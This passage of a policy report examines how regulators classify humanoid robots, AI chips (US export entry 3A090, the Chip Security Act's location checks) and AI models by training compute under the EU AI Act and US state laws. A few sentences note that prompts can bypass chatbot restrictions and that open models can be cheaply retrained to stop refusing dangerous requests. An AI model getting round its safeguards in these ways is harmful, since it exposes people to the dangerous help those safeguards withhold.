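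The argument that the codes help resale is stronger. Liu Chuanhou, chief operating officer of the Hubei centre, says a buyer could check a used robot's performance and repairs without testing it again. News Ghana's *China Launches Digital ID System for All Humanoid Robots* compares this to the history report on a used car. A seller would find it harder to hide a replaced motor, but only if the repairer had recorded it. An owner who wants to avoid the cost of a retest has a reason to choose a repairer who doesn't record repairs.

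That cost matters most for cheap robots. PrimeBOT's two models start at 19,999 yuan, or about $3,000. In a hypothetical repair where a new motor costs 800 yuan and the authorisation and retest add 1,000, the rules more than double the bill. A family would notice such a fee, but a factory with a fleet of expensive robots hardly would. A business director at Maxnova, one of the first companies to take part, told ECNS that the scheme reduces operating and maintenance costs, but she gave no figures. She also expected it to help the company sell more robots.

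The most serious objection concerns the live data. Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots* quotes a warning from the publication Six Degrees of Robotics that the register creates "a continuous data relationship between the state and the machine itself". It also doubts that other countries would adopt a scheme that gives the Chinese state such access. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *Embodied AI* that people in governments or companies could use robots' data to follow users around the clock and suppress dissent.

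The live data described so far is about the machine and does not include its camera images. But battery and joint readings from a home robot would show when the family gets up and goes on holiday. The scheme's organisers also plan standards for electronic geofencing, according to Guangming Daily, which would require the robot to determine its location. The proposed ethics standard would require informed consent for data collection, encryption of biometric data and automatic protection in private settings. Those rules would help protect people from a careless manufacturer, but they are less reassuring to anyone worried about the government, because it writes the rules.

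Most of the benefits do not depend on a live connection. The register could keep the code, the level and the list of repairs, while the robot stored its own condition data for an investigator to read after an accident or a buyer before a sale. A maker that wanted early warning of worn joints could ask the owner's permission. This would make maintenance somewhat less convenient but remove most of the reason to fear the register.

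### Home robots in the United States

Americans can buy humanoids too, but the United States has no register for them. Unitree's R1 costs $4,900, according to Ingold, and Figure AI began testing its third-generation humanoid in homes in late 2025. Unitree has connected all its machines to the Chinese platform, so an R1 in an American home may well have a Chinese code that no American authority uses.

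The Consumer Product Safety Commission is the main US federal agency for consumer robots with AI, but it has no mandatory standard for them. Ingold points out that its rules assume a product stays much the same after it leaves the factory. State privacy laws were written for websites, apps and fixed devices, and it is unclear how a robot should get consent from a guest who walks into the room. Liability could fall on the maker of the robot's body, the developer of the AI model, the company that combined them or the owner who gave a vague command. Perlo and colleagues also find gaps in European and British rules, and recommend mandatory testing and certification.

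Ingold proposes four tiers for the United States:

| Tier | Machines | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stationary assistants, such as smart speakers | low |
| 2 | mobile robots without autonomous arms, such as robot vacuum cleaners | moderate |
| 3 | mobile robots that use arms autonomously | high |
| 4 | humanoids that care for children, patients or old people | highest |

Makers that met the safety rules for their tier would be liable only for negligence, and the others would face strict liability, much as Scherer proposed. An inspector could apply most of these tiers more easily than China's intelligence levels, because arms and wheels are visible. The top tier would be harder to apply because it depends on how the robot is used. An R1 that folds laundry is in tier 3, but it may move to tier 4 if the owner's elderly mother asks it to help her out of bed.

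A register would help American households less than these safety rules would, because people usually know whose robot was involved in an accident at home. A register would be more useful for recalls. A maker that discovered a dangerous knee motor could find every robot that had one, but only if the record listed the part and a way to reach the current owner.

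## Performance classes for AI chips and proposals for built-in location checks

The United States classifies AI chips by how fast they do arithmetic, a speed that buyers can usually work out from a data sheet. Chips in the higher classes need a licence for export to China. Since 2022 Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, has repeatedly designed chips that fall just outside the classes, and officials have changed the rules to cover them. By early December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law that would require a way of checking whether smugglers had taken exported chips to China.

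### How entry 3A090 works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods that need export licences. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the full text of the entry as of February 2025. The entry relies on two measures.

Total processing performance, or TPP, is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Chips handle shorter numbers faster, so without the multiplication the result would depend on which speed the maker quoted. If a chip's TPP still differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. Performance density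 is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, excluding parts made with older processes.

A chip belongs to a class if it meets both conditions in any row for that class:

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

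A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. This mainly helps makers of gaming hardware.

Here are the results for three Nvidia chips, based on their published or widely reported specifications:

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Silicon (mm²) | Performance density | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
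| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | none |

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists about twice the speed in the table because Nvidia assumes the chip can skip half of the numbers. The rule doesn't count this speedup. The H20's TPP is 32 points, or 1.3%, below the 2,400 threshold. If the chip did 150 trillion operations a second instead of 148, it would fall under 3A090.b.

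The exporter normally classes the chip, using the highest speed the maker claims in a manual or brochure. This discourages makers from understating a chip's speed to regulators, because they would have to understate it to customers too. A laser seller can label a strong pointer "<5 mW" without losing sales, but few people would pay full price for an AI chip advertised as slow.

A designer could still lie to the factory that makes its chips, so since 2025 the factory has had to presume that an advanced processor belongs in 3A090.a. It can set the presumption aside if an approved or authorised designer vouches for the chip's performance, or if a trusted packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The factory can estimate the transistor count from the chip's area and the manufacturing process, without relying on the customer.

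### From the A800 to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the original thresholds in October 2022 to slow China's military modernisation, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence only if it had both a performance score of at least 4,800, calculated much like TPP, and a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The data rate matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share their results. The A100 narrowly met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a rate of 600 gigabytes per second.

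Nvidia kept the chips' computing speed the same but slowed the connection between them. The A800 was an A100 with its chip-to-chip data rate cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was a similarly limited H100. The H800 needed no licence, even though its performance was more than three times the threshold. A slower connection makes training less efficient, but engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

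A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the entry. It dropped the connection test, which put the A800 and H800 in the top class, and added performance density so that buyers could not simply use more small chips. If a maker cut the A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, well under 4,800, but its density would still be 6.0, so it would stay in 3A090.a. The bureau also added 3A090.b for weaker chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large systems.

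Nvidia responded with the H20, which has as much silicon as an H100 but only 15% of its arithmetic performance, so its performance density is low. This design wastes silicon, and a buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic performance of one H100.

The H20 does, however, read its memory faster than the H100, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350. When a language model writes for a single user, the chip has to read all of the model's parameters for each word or piece of a word. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can produce at most 48 of these a second and an H20 57. With many users at once, arithmetic speed matters more and the H100 is faster. TPP is therefore a reasonable proxy for a chip's value in training but a poor one for its value in running models.

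In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence too, as would any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. The government changed its mind in July, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue.

The US government then raised the limit substantially. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to China if the US government received 25%, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials previously expected to refuse applications for China, but now consider them case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes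 per second.

In 2026 the government seems to have set the new limits just above the specifications of an existing chip. The rule gives two examples of chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and the MI325X from its rival AMD. According to AMD's specifications, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes per second. In 2023, Nvidia had designed a chip to fit just under the limits at the time.

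The January rule improves on self-classification by requiring an independent American laboratory to test a sample of its own choosing before each shipment. The exporter also may ship to China at most half as much of a product as it has shipped to American customers. A volume limit makes sense because a class applies to one chip, but the danger depends on how many chips a buyer can connect. The rule had little immediate effect. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped. Nvidia later stopped H200 shipments to China.

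### What bunching costs in the chip market

These chips are the clearest example of bunching in any of the schemes so far, since Nvidia is very unlikely to have arrived at 2,368 by accident. The company did something similar with a gaming card. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia made a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700, just low enough for the exemption for chips not meant for data centres.

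The A800 and H800 lost only some connection speed and remained good training chips, so the 2022 rule largely failed to keep such chips out of China while these two were on sale. For the H20, Nvidia cut most of the arithmetic performance, which is close to what the 2023 rule was meant to achieve. The good point that critics of H20 sales make about memory supports adding a memory limit, as the bureau eventually did, more than it shows that the TPP limit was useless.

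Nvidia sold the A800 for about a year, and the H800 for even less, before revised thresholds covered them. Designing a new chip usually takes longer than that, which is presumably why Nvidia chose to limit existing chips instead. Exporters complained that the 2022 rule measured "operations" without defining the word, and that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule. The bureau denied that it was that hard to understand, but simplified the calculation.

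Companies asked for more warning of changes. The bureau replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Both sides are right, and no length of notice will satisfy them both. The lack of warning before the April 2025 decision on the H20 meant that nobody could design around it, but it also meant that Nvidia had already built its stock of the chips.

Measures of computing power had gone out of date before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced a formula counted in millions of operations per second with one counted in trillions. Regulators can reduce this problem by scheduling changes in advance. The limit of 30 billion transistors, for example, rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory. This works for a threshold that should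 follow ordinary technical progress, but regulators could not have planned for the A800 this way.

Congress may make the performance thresholds for chips harder to change. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes the AI Overwatch Act, which would set two thresholds in law. Exporters would need a licence above the first and could not sell to countries of concern at all above the second, higher one. Legislators' desire for this is understandable, since the executive branch banned, permitted and taxed the same chip within five months. But Casey and Lemley's advice to leave short-lived definitions to regulators seems especially sound for a product that changes this quickly, because an outdated number in a statute stays there until Congress votes again.

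### The Chip Security Act

A chip's export class determines where it may lawfully go. The class appears in the shipping paperwork, but neither the paperwork nor the chip shows whether someone in Malaysia, for example, later sent the chip on to China. The Chip Security Act is meant to address this. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster lead the House version, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026).

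The bill began as a plain requirement for a built-in control. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the original text would have required exporters to equip the chips with location verification within 180 days and to report any chip that turned up in the wrong place or had been tampered with.

The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 is looser. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provision. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go to or move within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" at the time.

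The word "mechanism" covers a lot. House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, lists the options:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
- regular certificates from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server
- other mechanisms that the Commerce Department accepts

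Only the timed replies clearly need software or hardware in the machine, so the department could carry out the Chip Security Act by sending people to count chips.

The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks, reports that in July 2026 senators planned to add the bill to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and a bill on chipmaking equipment. The defence bill that the House passed had no comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, so the two chambers had to negotiate.

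The bill was still not law on 4 December 2026, when Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose consent was needed had agreed to include all three measures in the final defence package. Her sources were unnamed, and negotiators had not released the text. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law in some form.

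### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

A timed location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

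distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur has a licence for 1,000 chips, and the server is in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away. A chip replies after 6 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is at most 200 × 6 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres from Singapore. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit would be 900 kilometres. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip is not in China.

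A slow reply is much less informative. If the chip takes 30 milliseconds to reply, it could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres of the server, including southern China. It could also still be in Kuala Lumpur, because network traffic and indirect cables add delay. The server can try again and use the fastest reply, since delays can only make a chip seem farther away. If the replies stay slow, somebody has to use a closer server or visit the building. The check is good for clearing honest customers and choosing whom to inspect, but a slow reply alone should not be enough to accuse anyone.

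Nvidia already sells its chips with something similar. Its Fleet Intelligence software uses communication delays and other server data to assess where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers install an open-source program that can read data from the chips but can't change anything, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On Nvidia's two newest generations, the software can also confirm cryptographically that the chip is genuine.

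Nvidia made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States on 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive was due to testify in the Senate. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitored more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia would also keep visiting customers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply. Until it does, this arrangement is weaker than the law would be.

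### The case for location checks

The main argument for location checks is that smuggling is large and hard to detect. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged several people with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In March 2026 it charged three more over a much bigger scheme, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a news story from June 2026, reports that the chips in the March case were worth $2.5 billion. At an assumed $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server, that would be about 60,000 chips. These are only charges, and the defendants may be acquitted.

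There may be more such schemes. In Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of Senator Mike Rounds says reports have identified at least eight Chinese networks with transactions above $100 million each. Rounds has a different remedy, a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting fines. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The two bills would work well together because an employee may know about a fake customer before any chip has moved, and a location check doesn't require an informant.

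Supporters also argue that verification would let the United States export more. The Center for AI Safety claims that without it, officials must either restrict sales broadly, which drives customers to Chinese chips, or approve them and accept a lot of smuggling. This is plausible. Since November 2026 exporters have needed licences for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because officials consider the risk of diversion higher there. An American reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that the new rules could be "vilifying an entire region", and that his company would gladly adopt Nvidia's software if it helped it get approval. A customer that can show where its chips are has a good argument for a faster licence, but the reported text doesn't guarantee one.

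Knowing a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and those chips will pass every location check. Location is therefore another proxy, in this case for control of the chip. To address this gap, the Commerce Department issued a separate rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in countries such as China. To enforce the rule, officials need information about customers and contracts, which delay measurements cannot provide.

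### Is a location check a back door?

Chipmakers first objected that the bill might be impossible to carry out. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine. Still, its decision to require location software from foreign customers largely settles whether the checks are feasible, at least for chips in ordinary data centres. Nobody has publicly answered whether they would be reliable enough for a court.

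The industry also fears losing sales to customers who don't want American tracking in their machines. Companies that make tracking technology dispute this, though they would profit from the bill. The most important of these customers are in China. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors (hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a chip) in the H20. The regulator pointed to calls by American politicians for tracking in exported chips. It published no evidence that the H20 contained back doors or tracking, and Congress had not passed the bill.

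Nvidia denied the accusation in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, which also criticised American proposals for kill switches. Reber argued that deliberate weaknesses in hardware help hackers and hostile governments. He cited the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993. It encrypted telephone calls but allowed officials to obtain the keys. The security researcher Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it the following year, and the government eventually abandoned the plan.

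The Clipper chip is a strong argument against secret access, but the argument applies only partly to location checks. Clipper was designed so that an outsider could listen to private calls. A chip that signs a random number gives the outsider no access to its owner's data and no power over what it does. The owner can know about the check, and independent researchers can examine the software. There is still the ordinary risk that the program could have bugs, and it would run on hundreds of thousands of valuable machines and communicate with an outside server. If the law required the program, a worried customer could not remove it. These are reasons to keep it small and open to inspection.

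The Chinese government's objection is harder to answer because it does not depend on a technical flaw. A Chinese company that legally bought H200s under an American licence would have to trust that software required by a rival government only reported the chips' location. Advocates can reply that the customer may inspect the code, but it would also have to inspect every update. Americans and Europeans worry similarly about China's register of humanoid robots, which collects live data on each machine, and it would be inconsistent to dismiss only one of these complaints.

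The risk to chip owners depends on whether the requirement stops at location. Aguirre's hardware controls would let a governor withhold permission from a chip, and Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill in 2027, which would require licences to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect. Under such a scheme, an American official, or a hacker who had taken over the licensing system, could stop a foreign hospital's computers as well as a smuggler's. Nvidia's warning about kill switches would then be justified. Congress could reassure foreign customers by stating in the present bill that the mechanism may report a chip's location and identity but may not disable the chip or read its owner's data.

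## AI models classed by training compute

The US export rules class AI chips by how fast they compute. The European Union, California and several other governments class AI models by the total operations used to train them. Developers can estimate this total before a model exists, so the law can apply early. But the total now indicates a model's abilities less reliably than it did when the EU chose its threshold in 2023. The EU has been able to fine model developers only since August 2026, and officials have so far mostly asked questions.

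### Two schemes in the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act classes AI systems by what people use them for, and general-purpose models mainly by training compute. A system is a finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and a model is the trained network inside it. Thousands of systems can share one model. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2025) explains that the rules for systems follow European product safety law, and that drafters later added rules for general-purpose models that depart from it.

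Systems fall into four classes:

| Class | Examples | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | social scoring, emotion recognition at work | a ban |
| High risk | sorting CVs, marking exams, scoring credit applicants | risk management, logs, human oversight, conformity assessment, CE marking, registration |
| Transparency risk | chatbots, deepfakes | telling people that they are dealing with AI or its output |
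| Minimal risk | most other software | nothing |

While preparing its proposal for the Act, the European Commission estimated that 85% of systems would face no requirements. The list of bans has since grown to nine. The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*.

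The provider of a high-risk AI system must put the CE marking on the system, its packaging or its documents, and register the system in an EU database. A system that is later changed substantially may need a new conformity assessment. The marking has no grades, and a surgical robot already needs it as a medical device, so a patient cannot tell from the marking whether the robot also contains high-risk AI. The database should be more useful, for example to a job applicant who knows which program rejected her.

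Providers do not have to do any of this yet. A 2026 package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, respectively. The Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards were late. Late standards also held up the drone labels.

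### How a model gets into the upper class

The EU scheme divides general-purpose models into a lower class and an upper class, the latter for models "with systemic risk". The lower class starts at about 10²³ training operations, for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission's draft guidelines had used 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The 10²³ threshold is only indicative. A chess program trained with more compute is still not general-purpose, while a model trained with less can be if it does many different tasks well.

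According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in the upper class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission takes to mean abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The legal test is therefore ability, and compute is only evidence of it. The relevant risks are large-scale harms, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over the model.

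Suppose a company in Lyon plans a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission expects the company to estimate this figure before the run starts. Under the rules on the Commission's *Article 52* page, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will pass the threshold. It may also argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, for instance because half the training data was poor and left the model much weaker than the leading ones. The duties apply while the Commission considers these arguments, and stop only if it accepts them.

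The company generally cannot get its model out of the class by adding safeguards. The Commission considers that a model still presents a risk even when safeguards reduce it to an acceptable level. The American laser rule is more lenient, since a strong laser sealed inside a printer counts as Class I. The difference makes sense if a model's safeguards are easier to get around than a printer's casing, and people regularly use prompts to bypass chatbots' restrictions.

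The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the upper class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The criteria are in the Act's Annex XIII and include the model's size, training data, number of users, test results and autonomy, and the tools it can use. A company can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation after six months if it has new reasons.

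### What the upper class has to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documents, inform the companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models in the upper class must also:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
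- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and intrusion

Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork only if their models are in the lower class. The provider chooses how to reduce the risks, and the Commission judges whether that is enough. The Act does not require a particular built-in control, such as Aguirre's kill switch.

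The Commission counts everything a provider develops from one large training run as one model, whatever the provider calls each release. This avoids arguments about when a model has changed enough to be new, the problem that made Karnow's registry unworkable. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 need not comply until 2 August 2027, so, oddly, a release in December 2026 may still qualify for the delay if it was developed from an old training run. A company could improve such a model a good deal in the meantime.

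A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a modification meets this test if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ operations. Retraining an open model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests takes only a tiny fraction of that. Because the one-third rule is only a guide, the Commission could still argue that such retraining increased the systemic risk, but the compute figure would not support that argument.

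### Who can see a model's class

Chatbot users see no sign of whether the model is in the upper class, because the Act doesn't require models to carry a mark. The provider and the Commission know the class from the notification, and a company that builds on the model may learn it from the documentation.

Everyone else depends on a list of models in the upper class, which the Commission must publish and keep up to date while protecting trade secrets. No such list appears to be public so far. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice and use it to show that they comply. The list of signatories is a partial substitute, but it does not show which of a company's models are above the threshold. Arab48 reported in October 2026 that the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta declined to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines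 and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

A mark on the product would be of little use to most people, since a chatbot as such poses no danger to bystanders. A public list of models would be more useful, because researchers could report models that seem to be missing, and a hospital choosing a model could check whether its developer must do the extra safety work.

### Working out the compute of two open models

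For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. To process one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, because it is a "mixture of experts". DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

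| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | no |

Anyone who used all 671 billion of DeepSeek's parameters would get 6 × 10²⁵ and put the model in the wrong class.

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on the hardware. DeepSeek reported using H800 chips for a total of about 2.8 million hours. At their top speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the chips could have done 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. The formula's estimate is a third of this, a normal rate for chips that spend much of their time waiting for data. The two methods therefore agree reasonably well, and an official who doubted a developer's figure could check it against the size of its data centre.

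Estimates must be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land. This makes models near the threshold hard to class, since a model reported at 8 × 10²⁴ operations could have taken 1.04 × 10²⁵. The error is small compared with the gap between the two models in the table.

### Thresholds in other laws

Other governments have mostly chosen a figure ten times higher than the EU's:

| Law | Training compute | Money |
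|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | over 10²⁵ | no condition |
| California's SB 53 | over 10²⁶ | extra duties for developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025 | over 10²⁶ | computing cost over $100 million |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | at least 10²⁶, set by decree | no condition for the safety duties |

Llama 3.1 405B is therefore in Europe's upper class but in none of the others. The lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, who compare several of these laws in *Beyond FLOPs*, complain that neither the EU nor the American regulators explained why they chose their figures. The criticism is fair, because a tenfold difference in the threshold determines whether a law covers a handful of models or dozens.

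In California, every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations has some duties. Those with revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A start-up with billions from investors and no customers could train the most capable model and avoid the extra duties. The revenue condition is easier to defend as a way to spare companies that cannot afford the paperwork, though few companies that can pay for 10²⁶ operations are in that position.

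New York's cost condition would have become outdated as computing got cheaper. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs about $160 million, assuming an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 35% of its peak speed. If the price of computing halved, the same model would cost $80 million and fall outside the law. New York later amended the act to bring it closer to California's, replacing the cost condition with a $500 million revenue test.

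Illinois's law, SB 315, differs more in when it applies. Zhang Ying (2026), in China's Internet Law Review, notes that the act lists both development and deployment as triggers, although its main disclosure duties still begin with deployment. The act also relies on yearly outside audits.

A US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese companies has the most detailed thresholds. It bans certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ for systems trained mainly on biological sequences. Investors must also notify officials of certain deals involving systems above 10²³. Other legislators could easily copy the lower threshold for biology. It addresses the kind of system that troubled Aguirre, a narrow virology model more dangerous than its general class suggests.

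### The case for compute

Training compute has an advantage over any capability test because developers know it before there is a model to test. The company in Lyon knows its planned compute months before the model is finished, which gives the Commission time to ask about security and the company time to prepare its tests.

Experts should also be able to agree on a model's training compute, calculated for example as 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion training tokens, even though they can disagree for weeks about whether the model matches the "most advanced", as the attempts to grade OpenClaw showed. Hiding a large training run would also require hiding thousands of chips and their electricity bills.

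The threshold also leaves out small companies, because 10²⁵ operations cost about $16 million on the same assumptions about price and speed. A university group that adapts an existing model for a few thousand dollars will not reach the threshold by accident.

### How the link to ability has weakened

When EU negotiators agreed on the 10²⁵ threshold in December 2023, probably only one or two models were above it. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models at this scale, which it describes as that of GPT-4. They can't all be among the most advanced, so the presumption now covers many models well behind the leaders.

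The proxy also misses models that perform well with less compute. DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, yet it did better on most of the tests in DeepSeek's own comparison. That comparison deserves some suspicion because DeepSeek ran it, but few specialists thought DeepSeek-V3 was much weaker than Llama. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn expect more such cases. They list several designs that need less compute than the standard one, including Google DeepMind's Griffin, which performed about as well as comparable models after training on a sixth as many tokens.

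Even within one company, a model trained with less compute can be more capable. Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the training that follows the first large run. Both models were probably well above 10²⁵ operations, so the EU's rule would class them the same way, but a threshold between the two would have put the less capable model in the higher class.

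Several techniques improve a model without adding much to its total:

A model can reason through a problem at run time before it answers. If it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, it uses about 100 times as much compute and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong. Its training compute is the same in both cases.

A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. Suppose a model that uses a trillion parameters per token writes 500 billion tokens of private training text. At two operations per parameter, this takes 10²⁴ operations. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, including that text, takes another 3.6 × 10²⁴. The EU counts both amounts, for a total of 4.6 × 10²⁴, but leaves out the compute used to train the large model. Aguirre would include that as well. New York's legislature covered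 distilled models by name, which seems the best approach because a developer who buys answers from a competitor may not know the competitor's compute.

Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on good examples, can make a model much better at one task, such as finding flaws in software, with a small fraction of the original compute. SB 53 and the EU both add this compute to a developer's total, but it is rarely enough to move a model across a threshold.

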